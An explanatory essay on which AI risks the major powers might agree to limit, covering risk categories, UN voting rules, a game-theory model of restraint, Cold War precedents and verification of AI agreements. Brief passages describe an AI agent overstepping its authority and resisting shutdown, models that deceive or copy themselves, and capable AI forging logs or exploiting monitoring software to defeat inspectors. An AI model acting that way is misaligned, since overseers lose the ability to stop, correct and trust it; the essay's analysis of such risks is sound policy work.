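# Which AI risks the major powers could agree to limit

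## What counts as agreement, and on which risks?

On 19 November 2026, after talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US President Donald Trump said the two had agreed that guardrails for artificial intelligence (AI) were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Two days later, a United Nations conference in Geneva ended without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

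Artificial intelligence is software that does work that would otherwise require human judgement, such as recognising a target, writing a program or answering a question about chemistry. Governments want it for their economies and armies, and the United States and China compete hard over the chips and models behind it, but they also face some of the same dangers. Diplomats have talked about AI in weapons for more than a decade, and about the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier models") for only a few years. Those talks have produced many declarations but very little law. Trump and Xi could agree on a sentence about guardrails because it named no particular risk and committed neither of them to any action. The delegates in Geneva, by contrast, were considering a proposal to write law about one kind of weapon.

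The major powers in these talks are chiefly the United States, China and Russia. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models. Russia is well behind in AI, and its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, but it is one of the three largest nuclear powers and has a seat wherever governments negotiate over weapons. Others matter on particular questions. France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons. The European Union has one of the most demanding AI laws, though its members vote individually at the United Nations. India is also a nuclear power, and it is one of many countries more concerned with who gets access to frontier models, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes.

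### Five kinds of risk

It helps to group together risks that have the same cause and would be prevented by the same restraint.

Nuclear launch decisions are the narrowest category. The worry is about AI somewhere in nuclear command and control, which means the people, procedures and systems through which a state orders, launches or holds back its nuclear weapons. An early-warning program might mistake a harmless rocket launch for an incoming attack and leave a president a few minutes to decide. TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that the states behind a 2025 UN resolution feared technical faults of this sort could lead to accidental use. To address this risk, each nuclear state would have to place a limit on its own forces.

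An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) defines these weapons by their use of sensor processing in place of human input. For example, a drone might fly along a road and destroy whatever its camera classifies as an armoured vehicle, with nobody confirming the strike. The Los Angeles Times reported that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have already been used in conflict zones, though not widely. Armies would have to limit themselves here too, but these weapons are cheap, numerous and useful in current wars.

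Non-state actors are terrorist groups, criminal gangs and individuals who do not act for a government. The standard example of misuse, which GCSP also gives, is a terrorist who uses a capable model to help design a novel pathogen. To limit this risk, governments would ask developers to test models and restrict access to them, and would police those who try to get round the restrictions. These measures would mostly constrain people outside government and would not require any army to give anything up.

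Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, a company might set an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) to test the defences of one network, and the agent might break into others and continue after its operators try to halt it. AI agents have already overstepped their authority, according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior. Overstepping is less serious than loss of control if the operators can still shut the agent down. The remedy would be testing and containment inside the laboratories that build the systems.

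Harms to citizens are those AI causes in civilian life through manipulation, fraud, discrimination or surveillance. For example, a political campaign could use AI to write each voter a different false story based on that voter's existing fears. The remedy is domestic law, but the government that would have to write the law may be the one carrying out the surveillance.

These categories overlap. Hackers could use a model to probe nuclear command systems, which is misuse with a nuclear consequence. Campaigners quoted by Excélsior warn that autonomous weapons are relatively cheap to make and could multiply quickly. Armed groups would probably end up with some. A weapon that attacks something its operators never intended is also, for that moment, out of control. When a risk fits two categories, the remedy can determine where it belongs. Keeping drones away from a militia is a job for customs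 officers and police, so that risk counts as misuse even though drones are weapons.

The sorting matters because diplomatic language blurs the categories, and the phrase "human control" blurs them most. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI, then said in the same interview that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The first version would cover the drone over the road, but the second probably would not. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which could just as easily refer to a runaway system in a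 laboratory.

GCSP lists four risks that it says nobody disputes: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that operators cannot control. Yet it calls the last of these the most debated. The list also omits the autonomous weapons that armies want for themselves, which is surely part of why it looks uncontroversial.

### Four levels of agreement

Governments can agree more or less firmly. Four levels are enough to tell most cases apart, and examples from outside AI show them more clearly:

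1. A joint statement records a view that governments share, as when Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia reaffirmed in Shenzhen that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".
2. A stated commitment tells others what a government will do or refrain from doing, such as China's promise, announced by the White House and reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028.
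3. A working mechanism consists of people, equipment or procedures that actually operate, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963.
4. A binding rule creates a legal duty for the states that accept it, such as the ban on developing and stockpiling germ weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

A higher level of agreement does not necessarily make verification, or checking compliance, easier. Customs officials can weigh the coal even though the coal promise is only a commitment. The Biological Weapons Convention is law but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret germ-weapons programme while it was a party. More than fifty years after the Convention opened for signature, the United Nations General Assembly was still asking member states whether an international agency for biological safety and security was feasible.

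So a higher level of agreement is not always more effective. A binding rule also applies only to the states that join it and stay in. By October 2025, 74 states were parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), but none of them had nuclear weapons. The same account mentions several countries that reportedly planned to leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines.

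The hotline, by contrast, opened as a mechanism without any commitment to limit arms, and both governments used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Diplomats call this a confidence-building measure, a modest step that reduces the risk of misunderstanding without changing forces or technology. The AI safety channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is the same kind of measure, although an agreement to set up a channel becomes a working mechanism only once each side responds to the other's messages.

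GCSP goes further and argues that states almost never start with a comprehensive regime, but build one from narrow, practical steps, as in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. I am wary of the aviation example.

Governments signed a binding convention on civil aviation in 1944, when the industry was still young, and much of the industry's safety reporting rests on that treaty. Nuclear accidents fit the argument better, since states agreed on a duty to give early notice of them only in 1986, after Chernobyl. The four levels describe how firm an agreement is, and governments do not have to go through them in order.

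The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would count as a stated commitment if both governments published the same promise. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. For now, it is somewhere between a joint statement and a commitment.

### How the forums decide

At a summit, the host government usually drafts a declaration, negotiates it with the guests and then opens it for signature. A government that dislikes the result can decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and the declaration still stands for the others. Because no government can veto the declaration and it creates no legal duty, readers learn most from seeing who signed.

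The UN General Assembly has 193 members with one vote each, and it passes resolutions by majority. Members vote on disarmament texts twice, first in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly, so two slightly different totals circulate for the same resolution. On AI in nuclear command and control, the committee voted 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and the full Assembly later voted 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The resolution "demanded" human control and oversight, but such resolutions are recommendations. Neither the 118 supporters nor the nine opponents, who include the United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, have a legal duty to comply.

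Many treaty bodies work by consensus, meaning they adopt a text only if no participating state objects. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva conference met, has 128 parties and follows this rule. A state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but any state can block it, and negotiators know this while they are drafting.

Suppose ten states consider a treaty on a new weapon. Eight want to negotiate, one does not care, and one, which makes the weapon, is against. Under majority voting, the proposal passes eight to one with one abstention, and the objector goes on making the weapon. If the decision requires consensus, the same proposal fails even though every state holds the same view as before, and the eight look for wording the objector would accept, perhaps two more years of discussion.

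Excélsior reported that 163 states voted at the United Nations on 29 October 2026 in favour of negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, and five voted against. Three weeks later, the consensus conference in Geneva could agree only to "elaborate" an instrument, and left its legal force open. The comparison is imperfect because the two bodies have different members, and a vote for a non-binding resolution commits a government to very little, so some of the 163 might have hesitated over an actual treaty.

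Human Rights Watch quotes its deputy director for arms as saying that some states have been "weaponizing" consensus against progress. The complaint is fair, but the rule makes sense because the objector is often the very state whose conduct the others want to change, and outvoting it does not bind it. Consensus can also succeed. A UN working group on the security of information technology, open to all member states, adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, according to its chair's remarks to the First Committee in a United Nations transcript. States that lose patience can also negotiate elsewhere. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, reports that states went outside the Convention to ban cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia have not joined that ban.

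The size of a majority is a poor guide to what the major powers would accept. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, but the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. A text adopted by consensus is usually weaker, though all three have at least let it pass.

### Bilateral talks and wider agreements

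Bilateral talks involve only two governments, and either can refuse. They can move fast and in private, and they often publish separate accounts instead of a common text. An agreement is multilateral when three or more states join it. Shenzhen had both kinds within a day. Trump, Xi and Putin made a multilateral declaration on nuclear war, and Trump and Xi had a bilateral exchange about AI guardrails.

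A US-China understanding on AI would still matter to everyone else. Most of the companies that build frontier models are in these two countries, so a limit that both accepted would cover much of the technology. It would also remove two possible objections in any forum that decides by consensus, and give other governments a text to copy or join.

An understanding between the United States and China does not automatically lead to a binding treaty. In Geneva, the American delegation pointed to the Trump-Xi talks about human control over autonomous weapons but still hesitated to accept such a treaty, according to Antena 3. Løvold (2026) reported from the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia, which had no part in the bilateral understanding, refused to accept even the word "negotiate". Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns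 for a treaty, and has little sympathy for either government. But the consensus rule is not in dispute, and it would have allowed Russia to block even a common draft from the United States and China.

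## What makes a risk easier or harder for rivals to agree on?

The consensus rule explains how Russia could block a draft on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but not why it wanted to. That same week, Putin had been willing to join a declaration against nuclear war. The declaration did not require Russia to give anything up, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons might have taken away weapons that its army wants. Scholars have studied for more than sixty years when enemies will limit themselves, and their work suggests that agreement is easier if both sides would lose from the harm, if neither would lose much advantage over the other by holding back, if each can check on the other without exposing secrets, and if the remedy does not threaten either government's hold on power.

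### Four conditions

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies who disagree about almost everything may still share an interest in avoiding a war that neither side intends, limiting the damage if one breaks out, and spending less on preparing for it.

A government can want to upset the international order and still not want one of its own missiles to go off by mistake. Trachtenberg (2025) therefore goes too far in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, where he doubts that the United States shares such an interest with its main rivals. He argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to upset the order that Washington calls stable. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reviews a broad range of past experience and finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm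 ones.

Two governments that both fear a danger may still fail to agree on terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off, which it credits to Schelling, between the benefits of cooperating and each side's wish for the best possible deal, which is strongest between rivals. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, that scholars who trusted international institutions had misread this problem. No authority stands above states to protect them, so they worry about whether others gain more than they do, as well as about their own gains. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to one state and 15 to the other. The first may refuse, even though it would benefit, if the second could spend the extra 5 on tanks.

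Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that worry about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but weakens when more are involved, because a state that turns down a deal with one rival may fall behind all the others that accept. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated this in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), where Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case. The dispute matters less for frontier AI, since most of the leading companies are in two countries and Snidal accepts that the worry impedes cooperation between two states.

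Governments also use arms control to gain an advantage over rivals. John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that successful agreements served more than one. A rival will notice if a proposal limits exactly the weapons in which that rival leads, even if the proposal is sincere.

Checking compliance can also make agreement harder, because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. They may see how well a base is defended or how little ammunition it holds. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses this problem to explain why states seldom limit their arms. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain it, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. Inspection has to be close enough to deter cheating, yet limited enough that the inspecting side would rather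 keep the deal than use what it learns to attack or build up its own arms. If no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides cannot make a deal.

Coe and Vaynman illustrate this with the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of which it was making. Britain resisted inspections partly because it feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material were, and that France would then stop believing in British protection.

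The two superpowers later found a way round the problem for intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They moved to a narrower plan with access to one production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the other missiles worked. The treaty followed in 1987. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. But they chose their cases for variety, so that share does not show how often secrecy was the deciding obstacle.

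The danger to a government can also come from inside its own country. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet Saddam Hussein went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, explain that inspections threatened his personal safety. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his security, and he lived in the palaces large enough to hide a laboratory. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Many American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

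Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as another case of the conflict between openness and security. Iraq is worth treating separately because some remedies endanger a government even without inspections. A ban on political surveillance, for example, would endanger a government that relies on informers, regardless of its effect on the military balance.

### A worked example

A simple repeated game shows how three of these conditions interact. The numbers are illustrative and measure nothing real.

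In a simple model, two equal states have agreed to refrain from something, and each round lasts, say, a year. Each state receives R in a round if both refrain and P if neither does. A state that cheats while the other refrains receives T, which is more than R. In each round, the honest state has a chance q of detecting the cheating. The cheat keeps receiving T until that happens, after which restraint ends permanently and both states receive P.

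How much a state cares about the future also matters. Let w be the weight it gives to the next round, so that at w = 0.9 a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. If a state complies forever and receives R each round, its total payoff is worth R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

The value of cheating, V, takes one more step. The cheat gets T now. In the next round, with chance q, it begins an endless run of P, worth P/(1 − w). With chance 1 − q nobody has noticed, and it faces the same prospect as before, worth V again. So:

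V = T + w[qP/(1 − w) + (1 − q)V]

Restraint holds if R/(1 − w) is at least as large as V. Solving for w gives:

w ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)]

T − R is what a cheating government gains in each round before detection, and R − P is what it loses in each round afterward. If the threshold is low, even an impatient government will keep its word.

| Illustrative risk | T | R | P | Threshold for w at q = 1 | Threshold for w at q = 0.25 |
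|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared accident | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Source of military advantage | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

In the accident row, cutting corners on safety saves a little money, but if both states do it, they risk a disaster that hurts both. In the military row, a state that arms alone gets well ahead, while an arms race leaves both somewhat worse off and roughly level. Detection also takes longer at q = 0.25, four rounds on average.

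If both governments have w = 0.9, the accident agreement holds in both columns, and it would still hold if the chance of detection fell to about 3 per cent a round. The military agreement holds if detection is certain but collapses at one chance in four, because it needs a chance of at least 44 per cent. Good inspection is therefore most necessary for the risks where it may also be hardest to accept, as the interwar powers found with aircraft.

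Leaders give less weight to the future, w, if they think the contest may end soon. If a government sees a one-in-five chance each year that somebody will win the AI race outright, its w can be at most 0.8, and at that level the military agreement holds only if violations are certain to be detected. Belief in a decisive AI breakthrough therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, whether or not the belief is true.

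The example leaves out a lot, including false alarms. If w is 0.9 and inspectors catch half of all breaches in the military case, compliance is worth 40 and cheating about 39, so the agreement just holds. If the inspectors also wrongly accuse an honest state one year in twenty, compliance is worth only about 37 and cheating becomes the better choice. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their own model's main results, but a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises.

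Real states are also unequal. A state that expects to win an unrestrained race may prefer that race to mutual restraint, and then neither patience nor inspection will hold it to the deal. The threat to abandon restraint if a rival cheats is also not always believable, because a sensible government that caught a rival with poor safeguards would probably keep its own.

The example also leaves out domestic politics, since each state in it is a single actor with fixed preferences. Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible. In her account, states that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. With more than two states, one outside the deal can cause the accident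 or take the advantage. According to Snidal's argument, relative gains are less of an obstacle in a larger group, but there are also more governments to monitor.

### Cold War precedents

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) attributes the decision to the clear benefit to both sides of preventing accidental escalation, and to the early devices being simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The devices presumably also suited the Kremlin politically, since they strengthen the leadership's control over its own officers.

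In the game's terms, T was no higher than R, because neither government gained anything by leaving its own warheads open to misuse. Washington therefore did not need a Soviet promise in return. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence about harder risks. The arrangement did not limit Soviet forces, and the United States did not need to check whether Soviet engineers used the designs.

The hotline required slightly more of each side. American and Soviet negotiators signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it entered into force the same day. According to the Arms Control Association, the hotline was meant to speed up communication and prevent an accidental nuclear war. FAS's *Hotline* says that each government was responsible for its own arrangements,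 and that the American view was that the link should generally be kept for emergencies.

Compliance was easy to check, because operators exchanged regular test messages and would notice a dead line at once. Secrecy was harder, because the messages needed encryption and neither side wanted to show the other its best ciphers. Both sides therefore used one-time tapes, a well-known method that is secure if each tape is random and used only once, and delivered the tapes through their embassies. The two governments modernised the link under agreements of 1971, 1984 and 1988.

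The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 even though germ weapons could harm everyone, so a shared danger is not always enough to make rivals keep an agreement. President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, having concluded that they added little to a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States gave up little by accepting the ban. Soviet leaders saw more military value in the weapons and expanded their programme after signing, with much of the work done in institutes that appeared to be civilian.

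With no inspectors, the chance of detection was close to zero. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Moscow admitted to the biological weapons programme only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

The United States did not resume making biological weapons when it became suspicious. It had given them up for its own reasons, so it never posed the threat of retaliation that cooperation in a repeated game depends on. Later efforts to add inspections met the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on the grounds that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

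These three well-known cases don't prove a general law, but they suggest that shared fear is enough for a modest measure that neither side wants to evade, but not for a ban on something that one side secretly values.

### Research that rivals could share

Rivals sometimes have to develop inspection methods together before either will trust the results. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a precedent and ask which kinds of technical AI safety work the United States and China could share.

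American and Chinese scientists are used to working together. They publish jointly more often than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, though most of those papers still have no foreign co-author. The two governments have had much less contact with each other than the scientists have.

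Bucknall and colleagues rate four dangers of cooperating with a rival in each of four areas of work. Safety research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere. It might help the rival catch up or pull ahead. It might expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. The rival might also use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area of work | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
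|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols rank as the safest area for cooperation because they record what both sides already know. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident, thresholds at which a model counts as too dangerous, and standards for protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft. The main worry is political, since governments and companies have often used standard-setting to favour their own products.

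Verification researchers look for ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. This work adds little to anyone's capabilities, because the developer already knows whether the claim is true and only has to prove it. But a country that helps to design the checking equipment could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

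Infrastructure means shared tools and computers. Software for running tests is fairly harmless to share, and an international network of AI safety institutes has used test platforms from both Britain and Singapore. A jointly owned cluster of AI chips is riskier, because whoever can run safety experiments on it could also use it to develop something dangerous.

Evaluations test what a model can do. To find its upper limit, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and the methods they use can also improve models, so sharing them could help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to think step by step, which began as a prompting trick and now appears in the built-in instructions of some reasoning models. Tests of whether a model can help with biological or cyber attacks also draw on specialist knowledge that governments keep secret. This makes them harder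 to share, even though rivals all have reason to fear a terrorist with a pathogen. Rivals could more easily share tests for false or biased output, but they may care less about those problems.

No rating is higher than moderate, which may make the whole field look safer than officials would consider it. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. The ratings also cover research on inspection tools, which is easier to accept than inspection itself. Even if American and Chinese engineers designed a sensor together, their governments could still refuse to let anyone install it.

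### What inspectors could check

An AI agreement might limit chips, data centres, training runs or the models they produce. Chips are the easiest to count because they are physical objects and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because enforcing a deal by detecting rogue data centres looks difficult. The parties would still have to agree which chips to register and find those that buyers already have, and the register would not show how anyone uses them.

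Large data centres need a great deal of power and cooling, so they are hard to hide, as battleships were between the wars. Their use is harder to check, as with interwar aircraft factories, because the same racks can serve a hospital in the morning and train a military model at night. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a dilemma for arms control in general, since states want to curb a technology's military use without losing its civilian use.

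According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors would have to account for the use of every known data centre and establish that nobody has a hidden one or a large, scattered collection of chips. The paper proposes six layers of checks, three of which rely on equipment. Security features inside the chips could log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, network taps could intercept data passing between chips, and analog sensors could record physical measurements such as power use.

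Checks built into the chips would reveal the most, but a state would have to trust the manufacturer, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Taps and sensors can be added to existing hardware, but a power reading shows that a machine is busy without directly showing what it is computing. No device helps at a site inspectors don't know about. To find such sites, governments would depend on spies, satellites and employees willing to talk.

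The hardest distinction is between training a new model and running a finished one, which is called inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would forbid large-scale training. It would let a technical body restrict the speed of connections between chips and, if necessary, the rate at which the chips calculate. These limits are meant to prevent large-scale training while still allowing inference, because thousands of chips usually exchange results constantly in a large training run, whereas small groups of chips can answer users' questions separately. The draft cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly adds round-the-clock surveillance to its inspections.

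Such limits would make a forbidden training run slower and easier to notice, but they might not stop one for long, because engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips. Developers also improve models by having them produce huge numbers of trial answers and rewarding the good ones, and much of that work is inference. A rule that cleanly separates training from inference today may need redrafting in a year or two, and treaties often take longer than that to negotiate.

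Once a model has been trained, counting chips no longer reveals where it is, because the model is a file that can be copied while the original stays in place. Evaluators can test the version that a developer gives them, but they also need proof that it is the version in use. Bucknall and colleagues describe audits whose results outsiders could verify, and methods for confirming that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data. Mathematical proof that a language model will always behave within agreed limits is much further off, and they call the existing methods severely underdeveloped. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot easily rule one out, because a better tester might have found it.

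Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could carry out inspections and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and Iraq's experience gives them a reason not to. The nuclear deal with Iran instead provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could likewise cover commercial data centres and leave out military ones. That would protect secrets, but it would exempt the computers that a rival would most like to see.

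These proposals assume that inspectors can keep up with the technology they inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand highly capable AI working for the other side. Such a system might find a flaw in the monitoring software or forge the logs that inspectors rely on. Missile inspectors did not face this problem, because a missile cannot help its owner fool a sensor. The paper also lists tools that will be ready in time only if research on them starts early, which in practice means funding it before any government has agreed to allow the tools.

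## Which risks do American and Chinese documents both name?

Two governments are unlikely to build inspection tools together for a danger that only one of them recognises. In 2024, two groups of researchers read what American and Chinese officials, companies and scientists had published to find out which dangers worried each government, and their findings were rather different.

### Forty-four documents, line by line

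In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which they collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. The documents included government rules, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations, think-tank reports, court decisions and state or city laws because they wanted to see what each country tells its own public.

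The researchers tagged every passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University archive of AI policy. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two researchers separately graded how far the countries agreed on each topic, then resolved their differences through discussion. "Strong" overlap meant most or all of the material showed the same understanding on both sides. "Moderate" meant some shared understanding with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

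The American and Chinese documents overlapped strongly on only two of the eight risks: poor reliability, and users knowing too little about the system they are dealing with. They overlapped moderately on five: systems that fail in unusual conditions, bias, models whose workings nobody can explain, weak cybersecurity, and "dangerous capabilities". The overlap on privacy was weak. The countries agreed less about remedies. Their documents overlapped strongly on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a wide range of people, but only weakly on five other approaches, including liability and risk assessments.

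These grades measure how similarly the two sides understand a risk, not how much they fear it. The American standards agency NIST defines reliability as the ability to perform as required without failure, and China's industry ministry and a related think tank, CAICT, use the word in much the same way. Reliability therefore gets a "strong" grade, but that doesn't show whether either government would give anything up to make AI more reliable.

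The sources are also lopsided. Federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, many of them from one executive order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023. Companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese quotations but only 22 of the American ones. Some of the comparisons are therefore between a president's order and an Alibaba white paper. An editor checked samples of the tagging, but Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how consistently different readers would have tagged the same text.

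### A search for extreme risks

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, looked more narrowly for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, giving priority to officials, senior academics and experts at leading AI companies. For Chinese statements, they began with the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that could match people at most intellectual work, and used the results to choose further search terms such as "existential risk". They searched for American statements in a similar way. They say the search was not meant to be systematic.

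American and Chinese documents both raise concerns about AGI and loss of control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, would by default end in catastrophe. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, told providers to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that loss of control could become possible within a few years. A bipartisan group of four senators asked for estimates of how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be, while noting that people disagreed on what the term meant.

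Wasil and Durgin conclude that experts in both countries worry about intelligence explosions, but their evidence for this is mostly Chinese, and none of the American statements they quote mentions an intelligence explosion. They also describe the Chinese scholars who speak of existential risk as an influential minority.

In a country with thousands of AI researchers, a search for statements acknowledging extreme risk will probably find some. Such a search can show that some influential people hold these views, but not how common the views are or how they rank against other worries. For example, the TC260 text that mentions self-copying models also tells providers to suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy" requests three times in a row, or five times in a day.

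### How far the choice of sources matters

In July 2026 GCSP claimed that the powers agree on little about AI except its catastrophic risks, which is almost the reverse of what Siddiqui and colleagues' grades suggest. Much of GCSP's evidence comes from frontier-model frameworks, incident-reporting laws, and a Strategic Foresight Group report that proposes a global compact on extreme AI risks. People write frontier frameworks largely because they are worried about extreme risks, so we should expect to find those risks in them. A collection that also includes rules for recommendation algorithms and white papers on product testing will contain more about reliability.

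The way Siddiqui and colleagues grouped the risks explains much of the rest. Their "dangerous capabilities" category combines weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-copying models, and the "moderate" grade covers all of them. Separated, they can be compared with GCSP's four supposedly undisputed risks:

- On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap", though American documents mentioned the danger more often.
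- On cyberattacks they found some common ground. The United States also worried about improving the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern", so part of the American fear was of rival states.
- On persuasion, American developers were openly concerned, while Chinese documents showed limited recognition of the danger. Chinese rules do cover algorithms that can mobilise the public, which suggests that Beijing has a related but more political fear.
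- On models that copy themselves or escape oversight, the researchers found some Chinese concern but far more discussion in the United States.

In the spring of 2024, GCSP's claim was well supported for weapons, partly supported for cyberattacks, and poorly supported for the other two risks. The two accounts seem to contradict each other mostly because they use different sources, but also because they are two years apart.

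They are closer on what governments should discuss. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that official talks cover national-security testing and keeping advanced AI from non-state actors. They would leave reliability to technical standards bodies, which would discuss it for commercial products. Strong overlap on reliability is useful to companies that sell software abroad, but it gives governments little reason to hold a summit.

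### The national texts of 2025 and 2026

The American evidence was soon out of date because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. According to Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Trump's replacement order made global AI dominance the aim of policy and called for a new action plan.

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It is mainly a programme for building data centres, removing regulation and exporting American technology. But it also says that frontier models may help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, and calls for federal experts to test models for these risks.

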